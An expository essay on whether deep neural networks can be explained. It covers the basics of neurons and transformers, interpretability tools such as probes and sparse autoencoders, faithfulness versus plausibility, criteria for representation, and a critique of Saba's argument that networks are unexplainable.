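# Whether deep neural networks can be explained, and how an explanation could be shown to be correct

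## What it means to explain a neural network

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another using a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers write the code that combines the weights with an input, but a training procedure sets the weights by running the program on examples and correcting it bit by bit. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how the models learn, but not what they learn. Networks trained this way now classify photographs, predict the structure of proteins and write computer code.

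Interpretability is the effort to find out what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability, the branch that studies the inside of the model, as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that a human can understand. Some critics doubt that any such translation exists, and Walid Saba, in Communications of the ACM's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, holds that deep networks can never have one. Judging that dispute requires some idea of what these networks consist of and what would count as explaining one.

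### From one neuron to a language model

An artificial neuron takes in several numbers and outputs one. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, if a neuron with a ReLU has inputs 0.5 and 0.8, weights 1.2 and −0.5, and a bias of 0.1, the sum is 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the output is 0.3. If the second input rises to 2, the sum drops to −0.3, so the output is 0.

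A layer is a row of such neurons that all take the same inputs but weight them differently. Their outputs are the inputs to the next layer, and a "deep" network has several layers. The numbers that a network computes at a given layer for a given input are its activations. Once training is over, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each input.

Suppose the right output for the first input was 0.5. The neuron gave 0.3, so the squared error is 0.04. Calculus shows how a small change in each weight affects the error, and training moves each weight a little in the direction that shrinks it. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 1.22 and −0.468, the bias becomes 0.14, and the output rises to about 0.376. In a network with many layers, backpropagation uses the chain rule to do the same calculation backwards from the output. The procedure is well understood. Students in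 a first course often have to program it themselves, as *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) put the code for a network that can learn to recognise objects at under 100 lines, although the trained network has millions of weights.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use a neural network design called the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text, so that in "The capital of France is" information about "France" can reach the last word. The MLP, a block of ordinary neurons, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Each block adds its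 output to the vector rather than replacing it. Leaving aside some rescaling, the final vector is therefore the sum of the starting vector and every block's output, h = h₀ + Σ(Attnₖ + MLPₖ). Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The model converts the final vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

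### Why the full arithmetic is no explanation

Anyone who has the weights can print out every step of this. For the single neuron, the printout is a complete explanation. The output was 0.3 because 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3. For a large model, a printout is just as accurate but of no use to a reader. Microsoft's Turing-NLG, a language model from 2020, had 17 billion weights. Processing one token takes roughly one multiplication per weight, so reading the printout for a single token at one multiplication per second would take more than 500 years.

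The printout is hard to understand partly because of its length, but also because no line of it is about France, or cats, or anything else the reader had in mind. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) illustrates this with two searches that solve the same problem, which is to find the input x′ closest to x for which the network's output is some other class. In the first, a bank's model has refused a loan, and the search finds that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have reversed the decision. The applicant can understand this and perhaps contest it. The second search, run on an image classifier, typically finds a faint scatter of altered pixels, invisible to a person, that makes the classifier confidently wrong. Researchers call this an adversarial example and treat it as a puzzle rather than an explanation.

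Browne and Swift conclude that there is no explanation without semantics, that is, without knowing what the numbers stand for. "Income" means something to an applicant, but the redness of one pixel means nothing to anybody. Good explanations tend to pick out one or two causes, but they need more than a small number of changes. Browne and Swift point to experiments in which changing a single pixel was enough to mislead a classifier on most images, yet that pixel explained nothing. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) makes a similar point about networks in science, which are fully transparent mathematically but whose formulas generally can't be interpreted in terms of the thing under study.

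Lillicrap and Kording describe a very demanding standard for explanation, an intermediate language in which people could write a Go-playing network directly, without training it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set a lower standard in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They say people understand a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another practical goal such as controlling it. A printout of the network's arithmetic meets neither standard. It covers only one input, and people can run the network again to get the next output without understanding how the network works.

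### Three questions about a trained network

A request for an explanation can be a request for quite different things:

- Why did training produce this network and not some other?
- Which parts of the input affected this output?
- What do the network's internal states do?

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that separate research communities developed to study the influence of training data, input features and internal components, even though they use much the same techniques.

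One can study the effect of a training example by deleting it, retraining the network and comparing the results, but doing this for every example takes a lot of computation. Even complete records of training may not help much. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that designers with full access to the learning process might still not understand how the network learns. Although backpropagation is simple and each training step follows an obvious rule, it can still be unclear why millions of steps led to a particular set of weights.

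Questions about inputs are easier to answer. A researcher covers patches of a photograph with grey squares and records how the prediction changes. Setting the two-input neuron's second input to zero raises the output from 0.3 to 0.7, so that input was lowering the output by 0.4. Such methods can reveal real faults. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the people holding them, and a map of the influential pixels could well expose that. But the map doesn't show how the network gets from the pixels to the label. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical input–output behaviour may run radically different computations, and any method that only varies inputs and measures outputs must then give both the same explanation.

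The dispute over whether neural networks can be explained is about whether they admit a semantic explanation, which accounts for a network's behaviour by what its internal states stand for, rather than by the arithmetic alone. In an example invented by Browne and Swift, a network classifies a picture as a building. They explain that one of its hidden neurons, which tends to respond to hubcaps, was only weakly active, at 0.32, and that at 0.87 the network would have answered "car". This explanation combines two claims, that the neuron stands for hubcaps and that its level of activity made the difference to the label, and either could be true without the other. For the first claim, Browne and Swift use a graded test, in which a unit means "whiskers" to the extent that its activity reliably goes along with whiskers. An explanation can pass this test and be plausible, meaning that it convinces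 a human reader, without being faithful, meaning that it describes how the model actually produced its output.

### The basic tools

Few neurons are as easy to interpret as the hubcap neuron. Browne and Swift report that earlier researchers found one neuron that responds to golf balls, tennis balls and footballs, roughly a human category, and another that responds to cats, foxes and cars, which fit no obvious category. Neurons like the second, which respond to seemingly unrelated things, are called polysemantic. Because they are so common, researchers mostly look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input or task that a network is said to represent, usually as a direction in activation space, meaning a particular pattern of activity across many neurons.

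Superposition is the leading explanation of why neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. A layer may store more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. For example, a layer with two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three directions spaced 120 degrees apart. Projecting the layer's activations onto one of these directions gives 1 when its own feature is present and −0.5 when one of the others is, and a ReLU turns the −0.5 into 0. This works as long as the features rarely occur together. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that neurons can become polysemantic even when a layer has enough neurons for all its features.

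If features do overlap in this way, a sparse autoencoder may be able to separate them. This is a second network, trained to reconstruct the first network's activations from a few active directions out of a large learned set. Its training penalises both reconstruction errors and activity in the directions. With settings in the range that Barez and colleagues report, an activation of 4,096 numbers might become 32 active directions out of 32,768. The directions have no labels, so a person or another language model looks at the inputs that activate a direction most strongly and guesses what those inputs have in common.

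A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, trained on a network's activations to predict a property the researcher has chosen, such as whether a word is a noun. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not whether the network uses it.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to work together to carry out a particular behaviour. In Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's example from a vision model, a curve detector feeds its output to later neurons that represent more complex shapes.

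All of these can start from watching the network run. An intervention is a deliberate change to an internal state to test whether the output changes as an explanation predicts. For the hubcap neuron, a researcher would hold everything else in its layer fixed, raise the activation from 0.32 to 0.87, and check whether the label changes to "car". Barez and colleagues include this kind of test in their definition of a feature, which must be causally relevant to the behaviour as well as predictive of the concept. This is much stricter than the correlation Browne and Swift use.

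### Four things that "unexplainable" can mean

Philosophers usually discuss the matter under the heading of opacity, with a definition from Paul Humphreys. As *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) quotes it, a system is opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know everything about the system that matters for knowledge of it. The opacity is essential if the agent's own nature makes such knowledge impossible. Humphreys gave that stronger definition for computer simulations, as *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) recounts, and for deep networks he speaks instead of representational opacity, where the trouble is that nobody can tell how the model represents the thing it is about. On the general definition opacity depends on who is asking and when, and "neural networks are unexplainable" could be any of these claims:

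- No explanation exists. The internal states stand for nothing, and there is only the arithmetic. Browne and Swift leave this open: either the tools for discovering the semantics of hidden layers are still missing, or there are no semantics to discover.
- An explanation exists, but no human could grasp it. Lillicrap and Kording raise the possibility that some superhuman entity could understand a trained network while people never will. Barez and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that some meaningful computations may have no faithful description in human language.
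- An explanation exists that a human could grasp, but nobody could find it or confirm it. If a concept can lie along any direction in activation space, Browne and Swift note, the space to search is essentially infinite. And a search might turn up several candidates with no evidence to choose between them.
- Nobody has found one so far. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) remarks that researchers can measure, replicate and manipulate everything inside a language model and still have little consensus on an overarching framework.

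Writers easily confuse not knowing an explanation in advance with being unable to find one later. If a network developed its algorithm during training, nobody had the explanation beforehand, but this doesn't settle whether somebody could work it out afterwards, with every weight and activation available. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes systems that are opaque in practice, because they have too many weights for a person to inspect, from systems that are opaque in principle, and places virtually all models trained on large datasets in both groups. It counts them as opaque in principle because they set part of their own program without a human necessarily overseeing the process. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* likewise argues that nobody can know which algorithm a network runs because the algorithm developed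 during training.

The arguments against explainability also support different claims. Saba argues that no explanation exists. The complexity of what networks learn is mainly a reason to doubt that a human could understand an explanation, and finding rival explanations that fit the same network equally well would be a reason to doubt that anyone could confirm one. A poor record of results supports only the claim that nobody has succeeded yet. These claims also require different evidence to refute. One confirmed semantic explanation of a trained deep network, however small, would refute the claim that no deep network can have one, but it would show very little about whether a model with hundreds of billions of weights can be explained.

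## When a description of an internal state is true, and when it is only plausible

To confirm a semantic explanation such as "this neuron stands for hubcaps", researchers have to show that it is true of the network, not only that people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls on researchers to judge an explanation's faithfulness to the model separately from its plausibility to human readers.

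Suppose engineers train a second program to explain each of a model's decisions in a sentence, using explanations written by people as training examples. The program learns to write what a person would say, and nothing in its training connects the text with how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because a judge would probably ignore gibberish but might act on convincing reasons that played no part in the prediction.

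### Why readers can't judge faithfulness

People's ratings of explanations measure plausibility, so they don't show whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that raters who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation wouldn't need one. Raters also have their own ideas about how a model should work. A faithful explanation of the image models that identify fish by human fingers would mention fingers, and a rater who expected fins would mark it down.

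Measuring whether explanations help people in their work doesn't show whether the explanations are true either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

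Many tests that don't rely on human judgment assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same predictions. But such models may work differently inside, in which case a faithful method should explain them differently.

Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect anyone to find a strictly faithful explanation. An explanation approximates the model, so it loses information and will differ from the model on some inputs. They recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. By this standard, a single counterexample narrows where an explanation holds but doesn't refute it. This is fair only if researchers say in advance where their explanation is supposed to hold.

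### The neuron that changed its meaning

The usual way to label a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested how far this method can be trusted, using BERT, a language model from 2018 that is small by current standards. They recorded 768 final-layer activations for each of 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, passages from a question-answering dataset built on Wikipedia, random Wikipedia sentences, and sentences from online novels.

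The top sentences for neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each of three text collections, although the model was the same. On the Quora questions, they were about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". On the question-answering passages, they began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. On the novels, they described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. Someone who checked only one collection would have found a clear label and had no reason to doubt it.

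Bolukbasi and colleagues then checked how common this was. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern, without knowing whether the ten were top sentences or a random draw. For 25 randomly chosen neurons, both annotators found a pattern in the top sentences 80% of the time, against 14% for randomly drawn sentences. Across the four collections, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. But both annotators also found a pattern for 82% of 33 random directions, each an arbitrary mixture of all 768 neurons. A pattern among the top sentences is therefore hardly any evidence that training gave a neuron a particular function. Later researchers extended this kind of control by running explanation methods on whole networks with random weights.

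This happens partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. The four collections also occupy different regions of activation space, so which sentences lie furthest along depends on the collection. Similarly, the menus of the ten northernmost restaurants in Italy will have things in common, and those of the ten northernmost in Japan will have other things in common, even though "north" doesn't stand for a cuisine.

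Within a single dataset, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that for 23% to 30% of pairings of a BERT neuron with a word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. The figure fell to 7.4% when they required a trend in both the novels and the question-answering passages. They didn't conclude that BERT's directions are meaningless, but they advise researchers to test every label on several datasets.

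*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), a later reply, argues that the illusion may not affect neurons that promote one particular next word, especially when the test sentences come from a varied corpus. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation only in one kind of text. The warning also applies to sparse autoencoders, whose directions people label in much the same way.

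### What makes "this state represents X" true

If a label holds up on every dataset tried, the internal state reliably correlates with what the label describes, but it may not represent it. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes representation from information by the possibility of error. Information, in this usage, is whatever one can learn from a thing's causal history, so it is always true. A representation is about what it is meant to be about, and it can be wrong. A rock that warms up in the sun carries information about temperature just as a thermometer does, but only the thermometer has the function of representing temperature.

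Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned these ideas into conditions that researchers can test on a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, paraphrase them as follows. A pattern of activations h(x) represents a property Z if:

- **Information:** h(x) correlates with Z. Formally, the mutual information I(h(x); Z), which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, is high enough that a probe can read Z from h(x).
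- **Use:** the network uses this information for its task, so that removing it by an intervention makes performance worse.
- **Misrepresentation:** the state can be wrong about Z. If researchers copy in activations from an input that has Z, the network becomes predictably more likely to treat an input without Z as though it had it.

The conditions fit a view of representation that the philosopher Shea developed for the cognitive sciences. Shea holds that representations are internal states that have an exploitable relation to the world and interact in internal processes to perform a task.

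The third condition, misrepresentation, is disputed. Harding and Shea hold that representation should explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation why it fails. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that neither explains anything alone, so misrepresentation shouldn't be a criterion for identifying representations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives an example that seems to favour Harding. A network receives two pairs of faces and has to work out whether the faces in each pair show the same expression, and then whether the two answers agree. If an internal state registers two different expressions as the same, we would naturally say that the network has misrepresented the pair, and this helps explain why the final label is wrong. The dispute may matter little in experiments, because if a network uses a piece of information, planting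 a false version of it should mislead the network. A state that passes the use test will therefore usually pass the misrepresentation test as well.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four further requirements for a language model to have something like a belief, meaning an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. The tag should mostly be right (accuracy), mark related sentences consistently (coherence), work the same way across subjects (uniformity), and influence the output (use). A state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

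Herrmann and Levinstein also answer the common argument that language models can't have such states because they only predict the next word. The argument relies on inferring how a system works from what it was trained to achieve, and that inference can fail. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans keep track of what is true in some domains because doing so helps them reproduce. Whether language models also track truth is an empirical question, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that the answer may be no.

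### Hubcaps, cars and unused information

Harding's conditions still leave room for argument about what exactly a state represents. Suppose a version of Browne and Swift's hubcap neuron is active exactly when a picture shows a hubcap. In a test set of 50 pictures of cars and 50 of buildings, hubcaps are visible in 40 of the car pictures and in 5 of the building pictures, where they hang on a garage wall. The neuron could be described as a hubcap detector or as a car detector.

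The neuron carries 0.99 bits of information about hubcaps and 0.40 bits about cars. If the network relies on the neuron to label cars, removing that information makes the network worse at labelling them. Switching the neuron on for a picture of a church makes the network more likely to label it "car". So "car" also meets all three conditions. As a car detector, the neuron makes 15 mistakes on these 100 pictures, but the conditions explicitly allow for mistakes.

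Whether the neuron's response to the garage wall counts as a mistake depends on what one thinks the neuron is for. *Use and usability* (2026) describes the same difficulty with a brain area that responds to faces and to objects that look like faces. Calling the response to an object an error assumes that faces are what matters to the animal. Harding's account also depends on choosing a task, and *Representation in large language models* recommends avoiding that choice in a general account of representation.

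In practice, it seems better to split the label "car detector" into two claims. "The neuron responds to hubcaps" predicts that the neuron will be inactive for a car with covered wheels and active for hubcaps on a garage wall. "The network uses the neuron's activity as evidence of a car" predicts how the network's classification will change when someone changes the activation. Researchers can test each claim separately, whereas "car detector" combines them and wrongly predicts that the neuron will respond to a car with covered wheels. Even "hubcap" may be too specific if nobody has tested similar objects, such as dinner plates.

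The case is easier when a probe can read information that the network never uses. Suppose one layer of a network that classifies film reviews holds two numbers, one tracking the review's tone and the other its length. The next layer multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 0. A probe can read the length perfectly, but changing that number never changes the output. The number therefore meets the information condition but not the use condition. It also fails the misrepresentation condition, because nothing the network does could count as mistaking a short review for a long one. *Use and usability* makes a corresponding point about brains, that information in a convenient format may not count as a representation if the rest of the system never receives it.

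Real networks rarely multiply anything by exactly zero, so they can use a property to varying degrees, and a network might ignore a property in one task and rely on it in another. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate another danger of relying on probes. They imagine a model with only two activations, in which true and false sentences separate neatly along one direction. That direction might track truth, or some other property that happened to correlate with truth in the sentences the researchers chose.

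### Why the same calculation explains a loan but not a picture

Both information and use are facts about numbers, and Browne and Swift argue that no calculation on numbers yields an explanation unless somebody knows what the numbers mean. Their argument compares adversarial examples with counterfactual explanations, such as the income that would have reversed the bank's refusal of a loan. For a classifier f and an input x, both solve the same problem:

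minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′, where y′ is a class other than f(x)

Here d measures how far the altered input x′ is from the original. A toy classifier shows how small the changes can be. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. A picture scores −0.4. Shifting every pixel by 0.005, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.5. The score is now 0.1, so the classifier answers "cat", although each pixel has changed by little more than one grey level out of 256.

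Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations in 2018, knew about the overlap and gave two reasons why the results differ. One is that research on adversarial examples uses unsuitable measures of distance. Euclidean distance squares each change, so minimising it favours many tiny changes over one large one. Minimising the sum of the absolute changes instead tends to concentrate them in a few inputs, which people find easier to follow. Browne and Swift agree that this helps, but cite the single-pixel attacks as evidence that it is not enough.

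The other reason is that adversarial pictures aren't "possible worlds", because they don't come from the space of real images. Browne and Swift find this unsatisfying. People see manipulated images all the time, and adversarial pictures have fooled networks even after someone printed them out and photographed them with a cheap camera.

They conclude that the difference lies in what the inputs mean. Even a counterfactual that identified race as the deciding factor in a hiring decision would be a good explanation of a bad decision, because race, unlike the redness of a pixel, means something to people. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, an adversarial example isn't unfaithful, because the network would have given another answer had those pixels been slightly different. So neither truth about the model nor plausibility is enough on its own for an explanation.

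Saba uses this argument to support his claim that deep networks can't have a semantic explanation at all, but Browne and Swift's own conclusion is conditional. If researchers can discover what hidden units stand for, the same search could run on hidden units instead of pixels and produce sentences about hubcaps. If they can't, Browne and Swift say the field should "concede defeat".

### Whether there is anything inside to find

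In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) thinks people have been too quick to assume there are meanings to discover. He separates two senses of "representation". In the functional sense, it is an internal state that affects behaviour or helps achieve some goal, and he grants that networks have those. In the relational sense, parts of a model correspond to parts of the thing it models. Nearly every term in a simple linear regression has such a correspondence. The lattice gas automaton is at the other extreme. It models fluids by confining everything to the points of a grid and advancing time in discrete steps. It reproduces large-scale patterns of flow, but anyone who studied the grid to learn what real fluids consist of would form false beliefs.

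The inputs and outputs of a deep network clearly represent things in the relational sense. Duede sees no good reason to believe that the layers between them do too, so he classes deep networks with highly idealised models. One of his examples is a network that predicts the formation enthalpy of materials, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. The chemists who studied it saw that its first layer grouped elements by their position in the periodic table, and that later layers seemed to deal with interactions between elements. They took this as evidence that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry, but Duede thinks they assumed what they needed to show.

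He takes apart several arguments for the richer view:

- Image networks have layers, as the visual cortex does. But the cortex sends far more information backwards than forwards, and these networks have no equivalent.
- A map of influential pixels may light up an eagle's beak and eyes. Such maps are compatible with many accounts of what the network does, and networks often rely on shortcuts, such as the blurred backgrounds of wildlife photographs.
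- Each layer builds on the one before. That shows only that a layer represents the previous layer, as a photograph of a painting of an orchard represents the painting. Information can also get lost on the way.
- Networks spread information over many units. If every weight contributes to everything, then changing one weight, or simply training again, changes what each unit contributes, so there is no reason to expect a unit to have a stable meaning.

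The last argument seems weaker than the others. Although another round of training would have produced other meanings, the present network could still have its own. Two students who invent their own shorthand will use different marks for "because", but each mark has a definite meaning in its own system. The argument does show that a label found in one network may not carry over to the next. Duede's claim is also that evidence was lacking as of early 2023, so better evidence could answer it.

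Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite view, that a trained network which generalises already contains an explanation of its own behaviour and that the researcher's job is to extract it. They argue from compression. An equation and a starting position are enough to record the motion of an ideal pendulum, because the motion follows a rule. A network that does well on new data must likewise have learned regularities from its training data, and these leave structure inside it. They use the term "ur-explanation" for the idealised account of how the network uses that structure to compute its outputs.

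Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where it also matches the model's intermediate steps. For example, one person might tell whether a number is even by looking at its last digit, while another divides the whole number by two. They always get the same answer, but a description of one person's method would be false of the other. For a network, an explanation is explanatorily faithful over a set of data to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer closely match the real ones.

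A complete printout of the network's arithmetic would score perfectly by that measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this, and call the printout a formal proof that the network produces its output for a given input. So they also want a good explanation to be much shorter than a list of the steps.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science to argue that an ur-explanation exists and that researchers could tell when they were close to it. According to the no-miracles argument, the accurate new predictions of the best scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth, so the theories are probably about right and things like electrons probably exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reason that because networks also make accurate predictions on new data, a network's internal states probably correspond to real things in the world. They reason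 the same way about a researcher's explanation of a network, which is probably close to the ur-explanation if it successfully predicts the activations at every layer and those activations pass Harding's tests under intervention.

Both they and Duede accept representations in the functional sense, so their disagreement is over the first step. Duede notes that networks which adversarial examples can fool still predict very well, so accurate prediction may not require concepts that make sense to people. A defender of the no-miracles argument could reply that blurred backgrounds really do go with wildlife photographs, so a network that relies on them has still picked up something real. That seems right, but it supports only the much weaker claim that the network likely tracks some regularity in its data, which may or may not have anything to do with eagles.

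The second step depends on how strict the tests are. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that the statistical thresholds researchers use may be far too lenient to establish explanatory faithfulness. They also infer that the ur-explanation is unique, but their argument doesn't obviously support this. Two rival explanations might predict the activations equally well, and the argument would then apply to both.

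Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that an explanation of a network depends partly on its purpose and on the assumptions of the method used to find it. Someone who wants a safety guarantee needs a more precise explanation than someone who wants to steer a model roughly. Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder, for example, assume that features lie along directions and that only a few are active at a time.

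Even if an ur-explanation exists, people might not be able to understand it. A network might depend on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which its computation uses but which no translation or effort could make understandable to a human. They call the opposite conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its weak form holds that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of such a system. They give no argument for even the weak form, but say that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it is true.

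## The argument that networks destroy the parts an explanation needs

Browne and Swift left it open whether anyone would discover what a network's hidden layers stand for. Saba thinks the answer is no, and that nobody has to look inside any particular network to see why. For him, explaining a decision means running the inference in reverse, from the answer back to whatever produced it, and he thinks the arithmetic of a neural network makes that impossible. In Communications of the ACM he sets this out as a short proof:

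1. There can be no explanation without semantics.
2. There can be no semantics without invertible compositionality.
3. Composition in deep networks is irreversible.

He concludes that nobody can explain a deep network. He credits the first premise to Browne and Swift and the other two to a 1988 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn.

Compositionality means that the meanings of the parts, and the way they combine, determine the meaning of the whole. This is why "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" mean different things although they contain the same words. Saba adds "invertible", meaning that one can also recover the parts from the whole. He says this is always possible in a symbolic system, because an expression's syntax shows how its components fit together.

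To show that networks are different, Saba uses Browne and Swift's hubcap neuron, which would have produced the label "car" at an activation of 0.87. Suppose the neuron has a ReLU and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with weights w₁ and w₂. Leaving out the bias, its output is 0.87 whenever w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = 0.87. Weights of 0.6 and 0.3 with inputs of 1 and 0.9 satisfy this. So do weights of 0.87 and 0 with a first input of 1 and any second input, and there are infinitely many other solutions. It is therefore impossible to tell from the output alone which weights and inputs produced it. Saba concludes that no meaning can come from any neuron or collection of neurons.

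If the explanation is semantic, the first premise is close to true by definition, so the argument depends on the other two.

### The rule-follower and the look-up table

Saba's 2024 article in Communications of the ACM, *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, returns to the subject with two robots that have to evaluate 3 * (5 + 2). The first, AG1, has a model of how addition and multiplication work, so it can compute the value of any such expression. The second, AG2, is a neural network that has seen many worked examples. Saba compares its memory to a "fuzzy" hashtable, in which AG2 finds the most similar example and gives that example's answer. Both robots answer 21. According to Saba, only AG1 understands the calculation, so only AG1 can explain it and evaluate expressions unlike any it has seen.

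The story confuses a robot explaining its own answer with a researcher explaining the robot. A pocket calculator can't explain why 3 * (5 + 2) is 21, but its designers can explain every step it takes. If AG2 really worked as Saba describes, a researcher could easily explain that it answered 21 because the closest example in its memory was, say, 3 * (2 + 5). This would be a semantic explanation, even though it describes a poor way to do arithmetic.

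Researchers have to examine trained networks to find out whether they work like AG2. Some small networks trained on arithmetic turned out to have learned a definite algorithm.

### What Fodor and Pylyshyn argued

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two theories of the human mind. In the Classical theory, thinking is the manipulation of structured symbols, as in a conventional computer, while in the Connectionist theory it is activity spreading through a network.

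They illustrate the difference with two simple machines that infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine has a tape and writes P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on it. The Connectionist machine has a node labelled "A&B" that excites another node labelled "A". In the Classical machine, the symbol A is literally part of the symbol A&B, and the machine's rule depends on that. In the Connectionist machine, only the labels have this relation, and replacing them would not change how the machine works.

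Fodor and Pylyshyn also consider giving a network something like parts by representing the belief that John loves Mary as the set of features {John-subject, loves, Mary-object}. This fails once the network has to store two facts, because the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally produces the same set as the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. Richer features such as "John-as-lover-of-Mary" would fix this, but the network would then need about as many features as English has sentences.

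Fodor and Pylyshyn's best-known argument concerns systematicity. Anybody who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", and a good theory of the mind should explain why. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, restate the point with a language that has only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of the four would work as a mechanism, but if every speaker understood all four, the list wouldn't explain why nobody understands just three. A rule that allows either name on either side of R would explain this.

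Saba's argument needs much more than this. Fodor and Pylyshyn don't deny that a network's states can have meanings. They say that Classicists and Connectionists both believe in mental representations but disagree about whether those representations have parts. Their definition of compositional meaning also requires only that the parts and their arrangement determine the meaning of the whole, not that anyone be able to work back from that meaning to the parts.

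They also grant that a network can have structured symbols if somebody uses it to build a Turing machine. They think this gives Connectionism little support, because the network would then be only the hardware on which a Classical mind runs. But the concession matters a great deal for explainability, because if training led a network to implement a symbolic procedure, a description of that procedure would be a semantic explanation of the network.

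### Why 21 doesn't lead back to 3 * (5 + 2)

Saba's own example counts against his second premise. The expression 3 * (5 + 2) evaluates to 21, but so do 7 * 3, 20 + 1 and infinitely many others, so someone who sees only the 21 can't tell which one AG1 evaluated. By the standard Saba applies to 0.87, composition in arithmetic is irreversible too, even though arithmetic is one of the clearest cases of compositional meaning. Fodor and Pylyshyn's Classical machine has the same property, since the A it writes doesn't show whether the original was A&B or A&C.

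AG1 can explain its answer because it still has the expression and the intermediate result, 7. If someone wiped its memory, AG1 could not explain where the 21 came from. Saba's comparison is therefore uneven, because he looks at the symbolic system's record of the calculation but only at the network's result.

A researcher can also keep a record of a network's computation by saving the weights and every activation. The four numbers in Saba's equation are unknown only if they weren't saved. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.3 and the recorded inputs are 1 and 0.9, the first input contributed 0.6 to the total and the second contributed 0.27.

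Even if the inputs were not recorded, it may be possible to recover them from the outputs of several neurons in a layer when one neuron's output is not enough. If only one neuron's weights and output are known, 0.6x₁ + 0.3x₂ = 0.87 has infinitely many solutions, including (1, 0.9) and (0.7, 1.5). If a second neuron receives the same two inputs with weights of 0.2 and 0.5, and its output is 0.65, only (1, 0.9) satisfies both equations. The inputs (0.7, 1.5), for example, would have given the second neuron an output of 0.89.

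It is also unclear why Browne and Swift's explanation should need the inputs. They said what the network would have answered if the hubcap neuron had been at 0.87, and a researcher can set the neuron to that value directly. Similarly, the applicant who was refused a loan can understand the explanation without knowing what combination of wages, rent and dividends would make up an income of £45,000.

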